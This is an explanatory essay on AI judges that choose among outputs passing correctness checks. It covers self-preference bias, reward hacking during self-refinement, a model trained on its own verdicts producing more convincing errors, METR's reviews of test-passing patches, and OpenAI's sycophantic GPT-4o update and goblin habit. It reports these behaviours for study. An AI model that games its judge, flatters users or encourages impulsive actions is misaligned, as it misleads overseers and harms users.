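When the same model writes and judges an output, its errors in the two roles are correlated. If it misreads a bug report while writing a patch, it will probably misread the report again while reviewing the patch.

In the earlier pool of 200 right outputs and 40 false passes, a judge three times as likely to favour any given right output as any given false pass lowered the error rate from 16.7% to 6.3%. If the model that wrote the outputs reviews them itself and approves 90% of each group, and the system picks at random from those it approved, the error rate stays at 16.7%.

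When a model judges only its own outputs, a uniform preference for its own writing doesn't change their ranking. If it adds half a point to anything it wrote, every candidate gets the same half point. Self-preference matters when the pool also includes other authors' work, or when the model scores its most typical drafts higher.

Training the writer also changes the judge, because they are the same model. The training might make the model better at spotting errors, or more likely to accept the kinds of errors it now produces.

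### How often models prefer their own answers

Studies of self-preference usually compare a model's answers with those of other models, and the results vary widely. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one set of chat prompts, some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average.

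Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers also depends on whether we measure its scores or its rankings. In the medical study, the model Terra had the most negative bias when scoring its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A harsh judge can do this by giving the other answers even lower scores. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so a judge that scores its own work harshly may still choose it.

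*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a tie-break. The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts and had two other models score them from 0 to 10. They counted two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

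As a baseline, the researchers used pairs of answers written by other models and picked one answer in each pair in advance. The table shows how often five of the judges chose their own answer and how often they chose the preselected one. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers presented in both orders.

| Judge | Own answer | Preselected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
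| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. So one can't assume that a model will favour itself when quality is equal. The answers in each pair were equal only according to two AI judges, and no filter had checked them for correctness. On deliberately difficult cases, this matching agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time.

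Yang and colleagues meant the baseline to remove general preferences for style, but it can't fully remove them. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and also writes the longest answers. It would choose its own answer every time and the preselected answer about half the time, which would look like strong self-preference even if the judge couldn't recognise its own work.

Newer judges may favour their own outputs less. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten models after allowing for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Before that correction, Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap in its own favour, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly.

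### Recognition, merit and difficult questions

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The main analysis used only pairs with one right answer and one wrong one.

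When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer in these pairs, that answer was right 97.3% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86.2% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in the pair. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, which is an argument for letting a strong model judge its own outputs.

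Chen and colleagues did not report separate results for pairs of correct answers, but their overall figures give a rough limit on how often Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such pairs. It preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's on 15.8% of all the mathematics problems, and otherwise chose GPT-4o's answer or called a tie. If both answers were correct on at least half the problems, Qwen preferred its own on at most 32% of those. This suggests that it often treated two correct answers as equal, at least in mathematics.

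Much of a judge's harmful preference for its own wrong answers may come from the difficulty of the questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours both about equally, authorship can't be the reason.

On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 54.1% chance of being better than the competing one. It gave other models' wrong answers about a 34% chance, so only about 20 percentage points of the preference depended on authorship. That result came from just 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons with many models, using other models' wrong answers as a control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the remaining self-preference appeared in larger models and in tasks such as following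 instructions and translation.

A good correctness filter would prevent most of the harm measured in these studies, but the judge could still systematically favour some correct drafts over others.

### Preference for predictable text

In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so this familiarity bias could look like self-preference. The bias can also affect a choice among the model's own drafts, because some are more predictable than others. It resembles the typicality bias that other researchers found in human ratings.

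Training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also strengthens the model's preference for predictable writing, self-judging could create a feedback loop in which each round narrows the outputs further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested both effects on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Versions saved at successive stages of training each wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family.

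The writing became more predictable with training. The trained versions' stories were less surprising per token than the base models' stories, by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. Each family's later stories were also more predictable to that family's final model.

Training hardly changed the judges' preference for more predictable stories. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories, and the researchers adjusted for length. When the prompt asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference grew by as much as one percentage point. Because the study had only ten writing prompts, the true increase could be as much as 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

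This is good evidence against a simple loop in which training quickly strengthens the judge's preference for predictable text. But outputs could still become less varied if the preference stayed constant, because its effect can add up over many rounds of selection. OLMo-2's base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2 points. The study also didn't test judges on stories from their own model family or filter the stories first.

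Other preferences changed more. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between the base model and the final one. The wording of the question also had a large effect. One version of Zephyr preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was better.

A preference for predictable text may also be reasonable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create less predictable stories of equal quality by sampling more randomly or by selecting unusual drafts, but some of the stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that made the same choices might have been responding to quality.

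### Repeated self-revision

When a model repeatedly revises its work, its own score can become a poor measure of progress. Pan and colleagues reported in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) that scores became inflated when one model both wrote and judged the outputs. The same year, Xu and colleagues reported in *Pride and Prejudice* that self-refinement amplified models' bias towards their own outputs.

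Later experiments found similar problems in newer systems. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its solutions with its earlier attempts in context. Its average accuracy over 16 runs fell gradually, while majority voting over independent solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. The experiment did not filter out bad drafts. Starting from drafts that have passed a check should reduce the problem, because the model then has fewer errors to copy.

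*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores. One change raised the score only because it matched the judge's phrasing. The developers had adjusted the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set. A judge that looks reliable after a few rounds of tuning may therefore be much less reliable on new work.

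Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered school math problems and judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to make the answers the model had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors that the judge could miss.

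After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed near 20%. A frozen copy of the original model also accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% before. So the writer had learned to produce more convincing errors, and the rise in acceptance was not just due to a more lenient judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's scores stayed consistent with it.

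There was no correctness filter in this experiment, but Zhou derives a limit that helps explain what a filter would do:

judge's pass rate − true accuracy ≤ 1 − true accuracy

A judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so if only 20% of them are correct, it can overstate correctness by at most 80 percentage points. The judge in Zhou's experiment came close to that limit. If 95% of an approved pool is correct, the limit is 5 points. The limit applies only to correctness, so the judge could still greatly overstate how clear or well designed the outputs are.

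Self-judging can also help. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model wrote its own rubrics (lists of criteria) for good reasoning. Its reasoning improved steadily when it was rewarded for meeting them, even without a reward for correct answers. Random rewards brought no improvement and sometimes caused sudden drops, so in this case the content of the judgements mattered.

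### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-critique in the reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. On tasks with checkable answers, the rewards came from tests and other checks. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 wrote several responses and then acted as the critic, comparing them in pairs. The critic used rubrics covering clarity, conversation and objectivity. Other rules discouraged responses that opened with praise for the user or explained their own merits.

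The developers first trained the critic on preference data. They then kept updating it with K2's outputs on checkable tasks, so that its judgments would still reflect objective results as the model generating the responses changed. This differs from a tie-break because the checks are used to train the critic, not to filter the open-ended responses it compares. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones gives the critic little direct practice at choosing between two good ones.

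Two features of the training may limit the harm from a poor critic. K2's method subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in score. A limit on response length also makes padding less useful.

K2 achieved an 85.0% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, ahead of the six other models compared. Language models judged the responses, and they may share some of the critic's preferences. But people also ranked K2 first among open models on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Both results reflect all of K2's training, so they don't show how much self-critique contributed.

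The developers acknowledge that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. If so, the bias comes from the written instructions and would probably remain even if a different model applied them.

### Using a separate judge

A separate judge should share fewer of the writer's mistakes, but the improvement can be small. Zhou had other models judge wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter model gave before and after it trained on its own verdicts. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

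| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama was the strictest single judge, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree barely improved on Llama alone. Other models also accepted the errors that the writer accepted, and rewarding the writer for getting all three judges' approval did not solve the problem.

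Having the judge solve the problem before it considered the candidate answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. In a tie-break, the same step could catch wrong answers that passed the correctness check. But if every candidate has the same correct final answer, they all match the judge's solution and remain tied.

Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict is less dependable. On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-14B's harmful self-preference from 59.5% to 27.0%. Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter control, found inconsistent effects, including increases in self-preference for some Qwen models.

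### Hiding who wrote an answer

Removing authors' names is easy and avoids one source of bias. According to *UDA*, earlier work found that showing real names reduced large models' preference for their own answers but increased it in smaller models.

Anonymity doesn't hide style, however. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing some of the wording made judges less likely to prefer their own worse answers. When the researchers removed more of the stylistic differences, the preference returned. Their tests suggest that judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them.

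Hiding authorship does little when one model wrote every draft. It could help when the system compares an original with its revision, because the judge would not know which version was supposed to be the improvement.

### Written rubrics

Rubrics divide a general judgement into specific questions, such as whether a patch handles an empty file. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that rubrics reduced self-preference compared with choosing between two answers, but did not remove it. In one test, judges predicted whether code would pass particular unit tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

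A filter would settle those cases by running the tests. The judge would then handle the remaining choices, which are often more subjective and where the evidence is less encouraging. On medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for communication rubrics than for accuracy rubrics. Combining judges from five model families reduced self-preference on an instruction-following test but did not eliminate it.

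Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority result. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average. To choose between correct patches, the developer would need different criteria, such as readability and the amount of code changed.

Who writes the rubric also matters. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria could write a few trivial ones. The researchers added a reward for outputs in a valid format, but a trivial rubric can also have a valid format. Their other safeguard, a reference rubric that the model doesn't write, is more likely to help because the model can't make it easier. A program can measure a criterion as simple as how many files a patch changes, without a judge.

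## What deployed systems show

A tie-break can help or hurt more when the outputs that passed the correctness check differ more. When people review passing code as they would for a real project, their reviews give an idea of how much is left to decide after the tests.

### Passing patches that reviewers would reject

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent never saw the tests written for the human solutions, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time.

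The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge into the project's code. The table shows how many patches had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
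| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the passing patches had about as many problems as the failing ones. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average. Four patches are very weak evidence, though, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had a larger sample and used maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. Most of the model patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so even a perfect judge of quality couldn't always satisfy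 them.

To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Some rejected patches were false passes that didn't fix the issue or that broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was mostly in code quality.

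The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so the variation may partly reflect individual taste. But it suggests that a judge trained on general preferences could miss what reviewers on a particular project want.

We can use the linear model to estimate how much a tie-break could matter here. Suppose maintainers would accept the better half of the passing patches for each issue. A random tie-break then picks an acceptable patch 50% of the time. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with the maintainers' standards raises this to about 62% with four passing patches and 71% with sixteen. If the correlation is −0.3, perhaps because the judge gives long patches higher scores and maintainers dislike them, the figures fall to 38% and 29%. The effect would be smaller if all the patches for an issue shared the same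 faults.

Developers can also get better patches without a judge. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Developers could add a formatting check to the filter, since a program can detect formatting errors. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may leave fewer faults for a judge to find.

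### What developers do with passing outputs

Some developers of coding agents have filtered patches with tests and then used a judge to choose among those that passed. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, OpenHands ran its agent several times on each problem, removed patches that failed regression tests or tests that reproduced the bug, and submitted the patch that a trained critic scored highest. ByteDance's team first tried a similar method, which it called simple. Both teams' benchmark scores measure only correctness.

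DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct answers and a required format, but the model's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers then collected readable training examples by sampling several solutions to each of thousands of problems and keeping those with a correct answer and a readable format. They used rules to detect repetition and mixed languages, then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, improve the wording.

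Later, they sampled solutions from a partly trained version of R1. They again kept only the correct ones and removed any whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning.

These rules are a second filter and do not rank the outputs. A ban on long paragraphs still favours a surface feature, but developers can see exactly which one and measure the effects. The rewriting step is harder to inspect because DeepSeek-V3 may have introduced its own stylistic patterns.

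The developers also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent, whereas consistency steadily declined without it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. They accepted this drop because people found the output easier to read.

R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. R1's developers preferred first-person reasoning in the training data because users find it more engaging, but they acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

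In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team describes an agent that plays the user and tries to run the code or commands in a response. The team discards responses that don't work. A separate judge compares every pair of candidate responses on accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and the team fine-tunes the model on the ranked data. The team reports a more consistent style, clearer language and more initiative in anticipating what users need, but gives no measurements of these gains. It also doesn't say whether the judge compared only responses that had passed the check.

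### A literal tie-breaker and its side effects

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an explicit tie-breaker inside a judge, although the judge works on general prompts without a correctness filter. For each pair of responses, the judge gives each one a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is. When the helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking changes them:

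new first score = first score + (3.5 − ranking)

new second score = second score + (ranking − 3.5)

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, the new scores are 4.5 and 3.5. If the ranking is 2, they are 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of three points. Responses that originally scored 4 and 3 stay one point apart, so the tie-breaker can separate tied responses by more than a one-point difference in helpfulness would. This should be uncommon, because a judge that gives two responses the same score will usually have only a slight preference between them.

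Training with this judge made responses much longer. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, which the judge never saw, so the judge wasn't directly rewarding long reasoning. The developers think the model was using more computation to earn better scores on its final answers.

To address this, they gave shorter responses in each group a bonus. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer could each earn a further bonus, but only if the judge's score placed them in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. A preference for brevity can therefore work well when a quality threshold limits it, although the threshold here relied on the judge's score and not a correctness check.

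*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a more cautious use of length. The researchers added a small reward term based on relative length, but only late in one training run. Their method didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the term would have stayed small even when all the responses in a group otherwise earned the same reward.

The same run subtracted up to 0.25 from the reward of very long responses that scored no higher than their group's average. The researchers meant this to penalise long failures. But if every response succeeds equally, they all score the average, so the rule as described could also penalise long successes.

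Before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen teams removed problems that were already too easy for their models. This reduces the number of groups in which every output passes the correctness check.

### When preference rewards lower other scores

DeepSeek's developers used a reward model for helpfulness on general questions. To make it reliable, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of training answers four times in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. Dropping the close pairs probably made the labels more accurate, but it also left near-ties out of the reward model's training data.

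Even so, training with this reward model led to reward hacking. The reward rose while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The developers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports a milder conflict. Training on human preferences made responses less verbose and repetitive but lowered scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows exact instructions. The developers mainly blame overlap between the training prompts and the test prompts. They add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions and suggest that a stronger reward model could help.

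As with the length penalty on correct answers, a filter wouldn't stop training from making such failures more common, so more prompts might have no passing response.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

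OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

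Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well.

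OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would also change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

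A correctness filter might have caught answers that agreed with a user's factual mistake. It would have been much less useful against flattery or encouragement to act impulsively, because neither has to include a false statement.

### How a style reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the search. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the increase was even larger.

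ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

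OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning spread the habit to these other outputs, and that reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data strengthened it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

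OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, despite never having the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

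### Applying these cases to tie-breaking

OpenAI did not limit either the user-rating reward or the Nerdy reward to outputs that had passed a correctness check. The GPT-4o update also changed several things at once, so without a version that left out only the user ratings, we can't tell how much they contributed. The evidence on goblins is stronger because OpenAI compared outputs for the same task and tracked how often the words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI did not report a training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the increase that reward caused.

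These cases also can't show how often such changes happen. Companies choose which problems to publish, and a repeated word like "goblin" is unusually easy to spot and count. A growing preference for one way of handling errors in code could go unnoticed for much longer.

A filter that checks only correctness would not have removed the model's habit of using goblin metaphors, because a correct answer can contain one. The habit also spread beyond the prompts on which OpenAI rewarded it, which suggests that a judge used only on passing outputs may still influence other outputs.

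The GPT-4o case is a good reason to test a judge's choices with evidence other than the signal used to train it. For code, maintainers could review the judge's picks mixed with random picks from the same approved pools, without knowing which picks were the judge's.
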